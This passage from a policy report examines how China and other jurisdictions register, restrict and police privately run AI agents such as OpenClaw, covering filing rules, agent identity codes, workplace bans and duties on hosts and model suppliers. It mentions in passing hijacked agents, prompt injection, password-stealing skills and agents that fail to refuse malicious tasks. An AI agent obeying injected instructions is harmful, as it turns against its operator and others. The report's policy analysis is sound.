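By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered 955 apps or functions that use them, according to the most recent notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each app must show the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives totals of 796 filings and 481 registrations for the end of February, so filings grew by more than half in eight months and registrations almost doubled. Three of the services filed in September and October run on phones, so a company cannot avoid filing just by putting its model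 on the customer's own device.

A provider that fails to file an algorithm first gets a warning. If it refuses to correct the failure, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). They can also order the provider of a generative AI service to stop offering it. The CAC acts against companies' products on a large scale. A July 2026 digest by the law firm Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. That is over six times the number of entries in the two lists, though a product can break the rules in many ways besides a missing filing.

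### When a private person would have to file

China's generative AI rules define providers to include individuals as well as organisations, but the rules apply only to services offered to the public in China.

A student in Chengdu who uses OpenClaw to sort her own mail is a user and has nothing to file, even if her parents also give the agent orders through a family chat. If she connects the agent to a WeChat public account, where any follower can put questions to it, she is offering a service to the public through one of the channels that the 2018 rules list by name. She would then need the lighter local registration if the agent calls a filed model, or probably the full filing if it runs on a model she has fine-tuned at home. A student is unlikely to write 2,000 test questions for a hobby, so she would more likely close the account, restrict it to friends, or carry on without filing. The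 rules set no number of users at which a group becomes the public, so a chat with 300 classmates is hard to classify.

In China, the duty to file depends on who can use the agent, not on whom it contacts. A student who keeps an agent to herself but has it send ten thousand letters to strangers is still only a user under the filing rules. Other Chinese laws may forbid what the letters contain, but the Cyberspace Administration of China will have no record of the agent that wrote them. The EU AI Act's exclusion for personal use leaves a similar gap.

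It is less clear whether people who only publish code must file, since uploading a fork of OpenClaw is not obviously providing a service to anyone. However, the deep synthesis rules also require filing by "technical supporters", defined as organisations or individuals that give technical support to a deep synthesis service. If a Chinese company built a public chatbot on the fork, a regulator could argue that the person who uploaded it supports the service. The rule makes more sense for a supplier under contract, who at least knows that the service exists, than for someone who has only published code.

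### The May 2026 Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued China's first policy document devoted to AI agents, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). The Opinions define an agent as an intelligent system capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. OpenClaw meets this definition, which applies regardless of who runs the agent or whether anyone sells it.

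Item 6 distinguishes three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user must always be able to know what the agent decides alone and must have the final say. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between the three kinds but do not define them. For example, an agent that handles mail might be allowed to sort letters alone, need permission to answer a stranger, and never be allowed to accept a contract. This would protect customers against a company whose product does more than they asked for, but it would do less for the stranger who receives the letter, because a person who runs an agent at home is also the user who authorises its actions.

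Item 11, the main provision on registration, divides agents by where people use them and how much harm they could do. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", the CAC and the responsible regulators are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting of information, platforms' own rules and industry self-regulation. Item 11 does not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects stricter treatment for agents in finance, health care, government, the courts and public security.

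A private person's agent would nearly always belong in the everyday group. Item 11 does not specify who should carry out the self-assessment, but the surrounding items are about developers, platforms and service providers. A privately run agent would also be difficult to recall because the OpenClaw Foundation, unlike a carmaker, has no list of operators to contact and could only offer them a new version.

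Item 34 of the Opinions encourages companies, universities and research institutions to take part in open-source projects on agent frameworks, interfaces and tools. It also calls for guiding China's open-source AI communities to pay more attention to agents and make them compatible with open-source chips, operating systems and models. According to Xinhua, the government wants the adoption rate of smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 90% by 2030. Requiring every operator to file would work against both the support for open source and the adoption target.

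Item 4 proposes to "explore" registration platforms that would give agents a digital identity, describe what they can do and let other agents find them. The platforms would also record an agent's developer, how it is deployed, the protocols it uses and its compliance certificates, but the list doesn't mention its operator. If one person has assembled an agent from a free framework, a Chinese company's model and skills written by five strangers, it isn't clear who should be listed as the developer.

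The Opinions have no start date and no penalties, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines. Some summaries mistakenly say that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026, the date on which separate rules on humanlike AI services took effect. The three authorities could not have put fines in the Opinions, because under China's Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and formal ministerial rules can create penalties. To punish someone for how an agent behaved, an authority would have to use another law.

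### Identity codes for agents

On 26 June 2026 China published *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection* (GB/Z 185-2026), a series of seven documents on how agents should connect with one another. The series covers agents' identities, descriptions of their abilities, how they find each other and communicate, and how they use tools. The state broadcaster described the aim as a unified identity framework for all AI agents (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China's first connectivity standard*).

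The series is voluntary. Chinese national standards marked GB are mandatory, those marked GB/T are recommended, and those marked GB/Z are guiding technical documents, which have the least force. But SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that the standards authority plans to make the parts on identity codes mandatory after organisations pilot them. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, warns that every agent operating in China may then need a code. The authority has not announced a date.

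The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”* (2026) describes how someone applies to an identity registration service provider for an agent's identity. The provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues credentials. Before working together, two agents must check each other's identity before they exchange anything else. Such credentials normally rely on digital signatures, in which one agent signs a message with a secret key and the other uses the matching public key to confirm who signed it. The provider can later suspend, restore or revoke the agent's identity.

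An agent whose identity has been revoked keeps running on the operator's computer and can still do anything that doesn't require a valid code.

The Chinese government soon went from exploring a platform to opening one. Science and Technology Daily reports that on 4 November, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, the organisers of a forum on agents launched a platform for registering and looking up agents' identities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, had opened its own identity network to the public in October. On 13 November the Cyberspace Administration of China and ten other bodies issued rules on distributed digital identity, a system in which people and organisations keep their own credentials and others verify them through a state-run blockchain. According to the text published by Beijing Daily, article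 5 makes registration voluntary and article 34 encourages the use of such identities for agents. The rules provide identities for individuals, public bodies, companies and industrial equipment, but have no separate category for agents. An agent's identity might therefore depend on that of its owner, which would at least let a victim find out whom to hold responsible.

A registration code is of little use for predicting how an agent will behave. At the Wuzhen forum, the engineer Wu Hequan pointed out that agents, unlike ordinary apps, learn and keep changing, and can call on other agents. An OpenClaw operator can replace the model, install ten new skills and rewrite the standing instructions in an afternoon. Unless the rules required a new registration after each change, the agent would keep the same code, and anyone who checked it would learn only that somebody had verified an earlier configuration.

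### How services could turn away an unregistered agent

Since 2005, China has required anyone who runs a website on a server in the mainland, including private individuals with non-commercial sites, to register it with the industry ministry. Hosting companies may not put an unregistered site online, so people who want to host a blog there have to register it. Those who object often rent a server in Hong Kong or farther away, where the rule does not apply.

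An agent on a home computer needs no hosting company, so someone else would have to refuse it if it were unregistered. In one approach, shown in the interconnection series, a shop's agent deals only with agents that can prove their identity, so an unregistered agent cannot place an order with it. At present, though, the unregistered agent can open the shop's website and log in with its operator's password, as a person would. It would need the code only if the shop stopped agents from logging in this way or learned to recognise them on its website.

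This may happen first on phones. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with a preinstalled agent. According to National Business Daily, agents on these devices should have a unique identity code that follows the interconnection standards, and the devices must pass tests of the agent before they get the permit that any phone needs to connect to China's networks. Xinhua adds that the notice encourages app developers to declare whether agents may operate their apps. 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026) reports that an agent's developer must check that it works with each device and list the supported models. That would be a lot of work for a volunteer who maintains a free fork.

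The government already grants such permits. Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* reports that a Nubia phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant was the first agent phone to get one, in late August, and that four more followed on 29 September. The manufacturer applies for the permit, and the buyer registers nothing with the government. The notice does not mention laptops or home servers. An operator who sends orders from a phone to an agent on a laptop uses the phone only to chat.

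Apps can block an agent even without a register. In December 2025, ByteDance released a preview of its phone assistant, which operated other apps by reading and tapping the screen. Users soon had trouble logging in to WeChat, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat and restricted its use in banking apps. But an assistant built into one model of phone is much easier to recognise than an agent that sends mail through an ordinary account.

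To exclude unregistered agents completely, services would have to make everyone prove repeatedly that they are either a person or a registered agent. That would burden millions of people who have no agent and create large collections of identity data. South Korea introduced a similar requirement in 2007, making big websites verify users' identities before letting them post comments. In 2011 hackers stole the data of about 35 million people from two popular sites owned by one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the following year, finding that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts and had driven users to foreign sites.

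### Agent identifiers outside China

Governments elsewhere register companies or particular systems rather than agents run by private individuals. New York has opened a register for large frontier developers, and the EU's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how to identify and authorise agents, mainly those that organisations use.

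*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, even an instance that lasts for only one conversation. Anyone dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most worthwhile when a system makes payments or contacts real people. A privately run agent is most likely to harm an outsider in these situations. However, their suggested implementation relies on a company that deploys the system, and a person running an agent at home has no such company.

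*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying agents through their operators instead, by extending the existing standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry one token that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent, and one that records what the user has allowed it to do. A bank could then see that its customer had authorised the agent to read statements but not to transfer money. This would not require a central register of agents, since the bank already knows its customer.

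Steven Adler and colleagues (2024) propose nearly the opposite: personhood credentials, which a trusted body would give to each person to prove they are human without revealing who they are. A website could allow only one account per credential, which would stop someone from passing off a thousand agents as a thousand people, though a person could still lend their one credential to an agent.

Some companies already use a simpler method called Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare and others have developed. An automated program signs its requests to a website, and the website checks the signature against a published key. In October 2025, Visa announced a protocol for shopping agents that builds on Web Bot Auth. Any operator can create a key for free, but a shop has little reason to trust a key it has never seen, so an agent from a well-known company has a large advantage.

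| Scheme | What it identifies | Who would issue or vouch for the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese interconnection series | Each agent | A registration service provider |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | Each instance, such as one conversation | The company that deploys the system |
| Authenticated delegation | The user, the agent and its permissions | A login service |
| Personhood credentials | A human, without a name | A government or another trusted body |
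| Web Bot Auth | The sender of an automated request | The program's developer, if the website trusts the key |

Authenticated delegation seems the most promising of these for addressing harm to strangers, because it links an agent to a person who can answer for it and places no requirements on operators whose agents don't interact with outsiders. However, it works only with services that require it, and email inboxes accept messages from anyone.

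### Registration in the three setups

China's filing rules already affect hosted agents to some extent. A cloud company that offers the public a ready-made agent with a model included is probably a provider and must file or register the service. If the company only rents out a server with an installation script, it is more likely that only the model supplier has to file. In either case, the operator files nothing but uses a model that its maker has tested and trained to refuse certain questions. The host could also automatically give every agent on its servers an identity code, much as it now handles website registrations for customers. If China makes these codes mandatory, hosted agents will probably be the first privately operated agents to have them.

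In the API setup, the Chinese company that supplies the model to the public has to file, and the filing process affects the model's output. The filing contains no information about the agent, because the framework, skills and instructions are on the operator's computer. However, the supplier has the operator's account, so a government could tell it to serve only agents with a code. The operator could then switch to a foreign supplier or a local model. Switching to a foreign supplier is harder in China than elsewhere, because the CAC can have access to foreign services blocked if they do not follow its rules.

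In the fully local setup, no company has to check for a filing or an identity code once the operator has downloaded the software. The maker of an open-weight model may have filed its own chatbot, but that filing covers only the service it offers. It doesn't cover the copy on a laptop, which the operator can fine-tune to answer questions the filed version refuses. If the operator opens the agent to the public, the duty to file applies in full, and the authorities could find the agent through the account or web address its users visit. If the agent stays private, an identity code would matter only when the agent dealt with a service that required one, so an agent that just sorts files and drafts letters for its operator to send would never have to show it.

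## Bans on use

No country appears to have tried to ban AI agents in private homes, but some employers have restricted their use at work. In March 2026, several Chinese government agencies, state-owned companies and banks barred staff from installing OpenClaw on office devices or required them to ask permission first. Employers in South Korea, Finland and the United States have made similar rules. An employer can enforce such a rule because it owns the computers, runs the network and can discipline its staff. A government would have none of these advantages in enforcing a ban in private homes.

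### What China restricted in March 2026

The restrictions came during a craze for OpenClaw. On a Friday early that month, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install it on their laptops. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) mentions students, retirees and office workers in the queue. The title is the Chinese nickname for running an agent, after OpenClaw's red lobster logo.

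Bloomberg News first reported the restrictions on 11 March, and The Star carried the report in full as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Anonymous sources said that agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in the previous few days. Some notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. Several required recipients to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. Others only required approval before use. One person said the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

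The same day, Reuters cited two unnamed sources. One said regulators had told staff at state-owned companies not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, from a government agency, said the agency had not banned the software but had advised staff against installing it.

Neither the industry ministry nor the body that supervises state-owned companies answered the reporters' questions. The restrictions on office computers are fairly certain because several people described them to two news agencies, but the rule on military families is much less certain because it rests on one person's word. heise online's *AI bot hype in China* and The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* both mention the rule, but they only repeat Bloomberg's report. Reuters could not establish how widely the ban applied. It is also unclear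 from the reports whether the ban covered Chinese products based on OpenClaw and what penalty an employee would face.

More than a dozen Chinese universities issued notices about OpenClaw between 9 and 12 March, according to AcademicJobs' *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*. Zhuhai College of Science and Technology banned the software on campus, told users to remove it at once and scanned for violations. Wuhan University of Science and Technology prohibited private installations on campus devices but let researchers apply for approval. Jiangsu Normal University allowed OpenClaw in isolated virtual machines or in the cloud. AcademicJobs is a recruitment site and not a strong source, but readers can check the names and dates it gives.

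The Standard reports that Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office advised users to take precautions. Hong Kong did not adopt a ban like the mainland's. Its government departments already had to assess the risks before installing any software, so they had less need for a special rule on OpenClaw.

### Subsidies and Chinese versions in the same weeks

While central authorities were warning about OpenClaw, local governments were offering money to companies that built on it. Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications. The proposal was still a draft open for public comment when the restrictions became known, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. Gordon puts Longgang's maximum at 10 million yuan for companies with a single owner, which may refer to a different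 part of the package. Wuxi, near Shanghai, offered up to 5 million yuan for advances in robotics and industrial uses. The Online Citizen reports that the districts also offered free housing and rent-free offices.

These policies can be reconciled, since a city can pay a start-up to develop products with software that it does not want on its own tax office's computers. But the restrictions did conflict with a project in Shenzhen's Futian district, which had used OpenClaw to create an agent for civil servants. State media reported on that agent on 8 March, three days before the news of the restrictions, and Reuters could not determine whether such projects would have to stop.

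Chinese companies kept releasing their own versions of OpenClaw. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) dates the first tests of Xiaomi's phone agent to 6 March, Honor's platform to 10 March and Huawei's assistant to 11 March, the day of the Bloomberg report. People queued at Baidu's Beijing headquarters that day to have OpenClaw installed. On 12 March SenseTime connected its office assistant to OpenClaw. Kalyani (2026), in *Raising a Lobster*, points out that the big companies' versions replace foreign models with state-approved Chinese ones, which keeps the data within China's jurisdiction. That removes one reason for the restrictions, although an agent with a Chinese model can still delete the wrong files.

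Engineers charged about 500 yuan ($72) to set up OpenClaw at a customer's home or office. Sellers on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace, charged about 299 yuan to uninstall it, and some promised to remove leftover files and viruses.

### How an employer enforces a ban

A state bank, for example, can check for OpenClaw on office computers that it manages remotely, because a program on each computer regularly reports what software is installed. The IT department can search these reports for OpenClaw's name or settings file, but it may miss a fork with a new name. An allow-list is stricter because it lets a computer run only programs that the department has approved, so it also blocks unknown forks. Allow-lists work less well on programmers' computers. OpenClaw runs inside Node.js, a common tool for running JavaScript, and a list that approves Node.js as a whole may let through anything that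 runs inside it.

The bank can also monitor its network. Encryption hides what a computer sends, but the bank can still see which outside services the computer contacts, and can block the skill registry and any model supplier it has not approved. It can do the same to a personal phone on the office Wi-Fi, which may be why some of the Chinese notices covered personal phones only when they were on the company's network. If the clerk switches her phone to mobile data, the bank can no longer see its traffic.

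If the bank finds an agent, it can warn or dismiss the clerk under its employment rules without having to prove a crime in court.

| Method | On an office computer | On a private computer |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The employer lists the software remotely | Only the owner can list it |
| Allow-list | The IT department decides what runs | The owner decides |
| Network monitoring | The employer logs and blocks connections | The internet provider sees the services contacted, but ordinary AI apps and programming tools contact the same ones |
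| Discipline | A warning or dismissal | A legal penalty, after an authority has proved a violation |

A government could in theory require monitoring software on every private computer, but people could remove it or use an older machine, and it would expose everything else they did. Even employers face legal limits on monitoring. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a Meta programme that records what employees do on their work laptops and does not let them opt out. Privacy and labour law prevent Meta from using it in Europe. A European employer can still enforce a ban on agents by checking a list of installed programs, which is much less intrusive, but it cannot watch everything its staff do to find a well-hidden agent.

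### Did the Chinese restrictions reduce use?

There appears to be no public count of OpenClaw installations at Chinese agencies, banks or state companies before and after the notices. Some of these employers may know, because they ordered staff to report what they had installed, but they have not published the results.

Internet scans cannot show whether bans reduced use. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's March notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, cites more than 340,000 OpenClaw installations worldwide that were visible from the public internet, while Ruan cites 135,000 from SecurityScorecard. The two counts may rest on different methods, and neither separates state employers from everyone else. According to the university's notice, older versions of OpenClaw accepted connections from any network by default, not just from the computer they ran on. An operator who changes this setting disappears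 from the scans but keeps the agent. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* told its users how to make this change. So even if visible installations in China had halved in April, much of the drop could have come from better settings.

The trade in uninstalling is also weak evidence, because advertisements show that sellers expected customers, not how many they had. Some people certainly lost interest, but Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) attributes this to the time, skill and money that a local agent requires of people without technical training. They would probably have given up without any ban. Kalyani wrote in April that official caution had not slowed adoption at all, but she gives no figures from before and after the notices. Neither account is about the bank clerks and civil servants whom the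 restrictions covered. For them, the inventories and discipline are a better reason to expect an effect than anything outsiders have measured.

### Employers and public bodies in other countries

South Korean technology companies restricted OpenClaw a month before the Chinese state acted. By 8 February 2026, the search company Naver, the messaging company Kakao and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun had told employees about their restrictions. Kakao said it wanted to protect its information assets and that its restriction applied to "our internal network and work devices" (Seo, 2026, *AI Freely Controls Computers*).

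Despite these restrictions, Koreans bought computers to run agents at home. Asia Business Daily's *AI Agent "Opeunkeullo" That Operates Your PC For You* reports that the Mac mini, a small Apple computer popular for running OpenClaw, had sold out on the country's main shopping sites. Kakao itself lets outsiders connect OpenClaw to its public developer platform, as Digital Today reports. This is consistent enough with its restrictions on software that could leak its own secrets, since it leaves customers to decide how to protect their own.

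Korean companies had made the same distinction between company systems and personal devices a year earlier for DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot. The telephone company LG Uplus blocked it on the internal network but could only ask employees not to use it on their personal computers, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Korean IT Companies to AI Main Ministry*. The South Korean government blocked DeepSeek on official devices in February 2025, after Australia and Taiwan had done so (Lim 2025, *South Korea’s government is the latest to block China’s DeepSeek*).

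The University of Helsinki (2026) has prohibited OpenClaw and similar personal agents on its centrally managed computers since 7 May 2026. The ban also names IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot, and it covers others like them because an open-source project can change its name and reappear in new versions. The university had already detected installations on its computers, with no reported damage. Researchers who study AI can apply to a dean for an exception, but they must isolate the agent, give it dedicated accounts, and let it process only open or synthetic data.

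Other rules also cover institutional data on private devices. According to Claw Times, Colorado State University bans OpenClaw from university devices and tells students and staff not to use it with university-related information. A professor who gave a home agent access to her work mail would break this rule. Texas has a comparable system for apps that the state considers a security risk, which began in 2022 with TikTok in mind. Even local governments must adopt a policy on such apps, according to Panola College's *Prohibited Technologies Security Policy* (2026). UT Austin's *Prohibited Technology and Covered Applications* describes a block on equipment that the state owns or leases. The University of Texas at Arlington also forbids employees to install listed technologies on any personal device that they use for university business, including email. The university could hardly check every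 such phone, but it can refuse to connect a phone whose owner does not accept management software.

The US federal government has banned a supplier rather than a type of software. In an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public in October, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' tools that use DeepSeek's models, according to Stan (2026), *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*. It would presumably apply to an OpenClaw agent running on a DeepSeek model in a federal office, but not to the same agent running on an American model. The order does not bind private users.

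### What a ban on private use would require

China comes closest to restricting private use, through the reported rules on personal devices and military families. Both rules depend on an employment relationship. A bank can restrict what a clerk does on her own phone because it employs her, and the army could presumably hold a soldier responsible for what his wife installs. China did not extend the ban to the general public, as heise online noted at the time.

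A government that wanted a broader ban would have to define what it covered. A law that named OpenClaw would not cover its forks, as Helsinki realised. Banning any software that lets a language model take actions would also ban ordinary programming assistants and the agents that phone makers now install. An employer can ask its IT department to settle doubtful cases, but a criminal law has to define in advance what is illegal.

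To enforce a ban, the authorities would need to find violators. Letters from an agent look like letters from its operator, so the police would have to rely on informers, scans for badly secured installations, or records from model suppliers and cloud hosts. In most democracies they would also need specific grounds for suspicion before they could search a home or seize a computer. A payment to a model supplier would be poor grounds, since millions of people pay for chatbots.

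Transcripts on a seized computer could show what an agent did and when, but the operator could delete them or encrypt the disk. The program alone would be weaker evidence of use, because many developers download code to read it. A ban on possessing the code would remove the need to prove use, but in the United States it would face the free-speech objections that courts raised to earlier controls on publishing encryption code.

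A ban on private agents would probably give the police an extra charge against people they had already noticed, while most operators would go unpunished. One precedent is France's former ban on unauthorised encryption, which the police had no practical way to enforce in people's homes. China similarly forbids people to use unapproved VPN services to get around its internet blocks. In December 2018, police in Guangdong fined a man 1,000 yuan for using one called Lantern, but a great many others have used such services without penalty.

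### Does a partial ban protect what matters most?

The case for a partial ban is that a hijacked agent could do more damage on an office computer than on a personal one. A bank's systems hold the accounts of millions of customers who never agreed to let a clerk experiment with an agent. An attacker who hijacks the clerk's agent may also be able to move from her computer to others on the network. On a student's laptop, a hijacked agent mainly endangers the student and the people she writes to. A partial ban therefore covers the places where the risk is greatest and the ban can be enforced, while leaving private individuals free to find out what agents are useful for.

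The objection to a partial ban is that staff may keep using agents where their employer cannot see them. This is tempting because, as Krebs on Security (2026) observes, OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, and for most adults that includes work. If a bank clerk forwards documents to her private address so that her agent at home can summarise them, the bank loses control of them and has no log of what happens to them.

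No one knows how often employees do this, and the objection is stronger against some bans than others. It is weak where staff cannot take the data home, as with a bank's payment systems, and much stronger at a university, where people work on their own laptops and expect to choose their tools. An approval procedure like Helsinki's gives curious staff a legal way to try an agent and gives the employer a chance to isolate it. The Chinese orders to report existing installations could also have worked well, provided that staff did not expect to be punished for what they reported.

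A partial ban does nothing about private agents that bother strangers, because a rule about office computers does not cover them.

### Bans in the three setups

A ban on installing software can fail to cover an agent that runs on a cloud company's server, because a bank clerk can give it orders from the office through a browser or WeChat without installing anything. The bank can block the cloud company's website, but it may need WeChat for its own business. A rule like Colorado State's, which forbids using the agent on the employer's information, covers this case in principle. A ban on private use would be easiest to enforce in this hosted setup, since the host has a list of its customers and can shut down their agents.

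When an agent connects to its model through an API, an employer can find the agent on an office computer through the software inventory and block the connection. On a home computer, the agent's connection looks the same to the internet provider as that of any other program using the same model, so a government would need the model supplier's help to identify the people running the agent.

When the model runs on the same machine as the agent, network monitoring is of little use, even at the office. An allow-list can still block both the fork and the program that runs the model. At home, an operator who turns off the update check and uses the built-in chat page can run the agent without producing any network traffic that reveals it. The police would have to hear about it from someone who knew the operator, or find it while searching the computer for another reason.

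## Duties on cloud hosts, model suppliers and software stores

Police can seldom find an agent in a private home, but most privately run agents depend on at least one company, and a government can give that company orders. Large companies comply quickly. In July 2026, just as new rules took effect, two of China's best-known chatbot apps withdrew the custom agents their users had made. But so far, hardly any laws require companies to check what their customers' own agents do. One of the restrictions that OpenClaw operators felt most in 2026 was a change Anthropic made, for commercial reasons, to how it charged for its models.

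### What EU law requires of hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. A hosting service, meaning a company that stores content for its customers, must let anyone report illegal content, decide on each report, and tell the customer why if it removes something. It is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts promptly once it learns of it. National authorities can order it to remove a particular item or identify a particular customer, but they may not make it monitor everything it stores.

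An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads its customers' content to the public. It has extra duties, such as handling appeals and suspending people who keep posting illegal content. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are exempt from most of these extra duties, but not from the basic ones.

The EU's Digital Services Act has no special exemption for code-sharing sites. The 2019 EU copyright directive does exempt open-source development sites from its strictest part, which requires large upload sites to try to keep out unlicensed music and films.

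| Service | Likely position under the Digital Services Act | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Hosting service | Must act on reports and give reasons |
| ClawHub | Online platform run by a small organisation | The same basic duties, without most of the extra ones |
| GitHub | Online platform owned by Microsoft, so not small | Basic and extra duties |
| Messaging app | Not an online platform for private chats | Few duties over what an agent and its operator write to each other |
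| Model supplier's API | Unclear, because the model writes the content itself | Possibly none |

These rules apply only to illegal content. A skill that steals passwords is illegal, so ClawHub would have to act if someone reported it. OpenClaw's code is legal, and so is a rented server with an agent on it. If an agent posts a false accusation on a social network, the victim can ask the network to remove the post, but the Digital Services Act gives nobody a reason to shut down the agent.

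### Cloud hosts and the tests of one-click deployments

Fortune reported that by mid-March 2026 Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had begun to offer OpenClaw or something derived from it on their cloud services. In a one-click deployment, the customer picks an image, which is a copy of a complete system with the agent already installed. The host can switch off any server, and in this case it also knows which customers chose an agent. It is much harder for the host to tell that a customer is running OpenClaw if the customer rented an empty server and installed it by hand.

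Chinese law already requires network companies to keep logs for at least six months and to assist the police. The authorities have mostly relied on advice to deal with agents. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, the national cybersecurity emergency team has written guidance specifically for cloud providers. The newsletter also says the country's AI Industry Alliance sees working through these providers as the main way to make agents safer, and has been collecting good practices from them and running security tests.

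Testing images is an efficient way to improve security because an unsafe setting in one popular image ends up on every server created from it, and the host can correct it for all new customers at once. But the alliance does not appear to have published any results, so outsiders cannot tell which deployments it tested or whether they passed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which led the writing of the alliance's guide on OpenClaw, has published anonymised results from related tests of agents on phones and other devices. In early 2026 these agents rarely generated harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The academy then invited companies to register for a new round in June and July, with certificates and published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Participation is voluntary,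 so companies that expect to do badly can stay away.

The alliance, or AIIA, published its guide in April 2026 as a checklist for people who use agents like OpenClaw and the companies that supply them. Under the guide, a supplier should isolate the agent from other systems, turn high-risk tools off by default, and make the agent ask a human before it changes data or runs scripts. It should also filter the model's inputs and outputs, and delete the server, its storage and its access keys when the customer leaves. The guide makes private users directly responsible for how they use the agent and for the consequences. This is unsurprising, since those users are customers of the companies that helped to write it, which include Tencent's cloud division, Baidu and Huawei.

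Hosts have adopted some of this. Alibaba's JVS Claw app lets people use an agent from a smartphone while keeping the agent isolated in the cloud, according to Caixin Global. For customers who run OpenClaw themselves, Alibaba Cloud's *OpenClaw Runtime Protection Plugin Installation Guide* describes an add-on that checks for leaks of sensitive information, malicious files and prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's orders). Customers must install and authorise the add-on. Huawei Cloud's *Preparations* tells customers to read a list of risks before installation and advises them to keep the agent separate from their other systems.

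These precautions mainly protect the operator and the host. A well-isolated agent with no malicious files can still send ten thousand unwanted letters, because its operator set it up to send letters.

### How Anthropic made OpenClaw more expensive

On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use its flat-rate Pro and Max plans with outside agent frameworks, starting with OpenClaw. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), operators could continue by buying extra usage or switching to an API key, which is billed per request. Anthropic gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

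Anthropic said it had limited capacity and was prioritizing its own products. A flat rate works if most customers use much less than they could. Someone chatting with Claude may send a few messages a day, while an OpenClaw agent on its default timer wakes 48 times a day and may call the model several times whenever it finds a task.

Costs rose by up to 50 times for some users, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* gives its writer's own costs. He subscribes to the Max plan, which costs $100 or $200 a month, and describes himself as a demanding user. His agent now cost $25 to $50 a day, or $750 to $1,500 a month. Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, though by then he worked for OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

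Anthropic could enforce this change easily because it only had to distinguish subscription logins from API keys. Controlling what agents do would be harder. A supplier can usually recognise the official version of OpenClaw by its base prompt and list of tools, but a fork can use different wording. The supplier can read a letter the model drafts, but it often cannot tell whether the recipient is a stranger or whether the operator will check the letter before it goes out.

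Suppliers look for some kinds of abuse. The Chinese company MiniMax detects and blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software with its models, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's summary of a statement by China's internet regulator, the CAC. A government could require similar checks for other harms, for example by making suppliers investigate accounts whose agents produce thousands of near-identical letters. No AI law in force in the EU or the American states requires this.

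Operators who lose access to one supplier, or can no longer afford it, can try another. Caixin Global reported in March that two OpenClaw tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one, more than 60 times as much. Anthropic's change gave operators another reason to move to suppliers that are harder for American and European authorities to regulate.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

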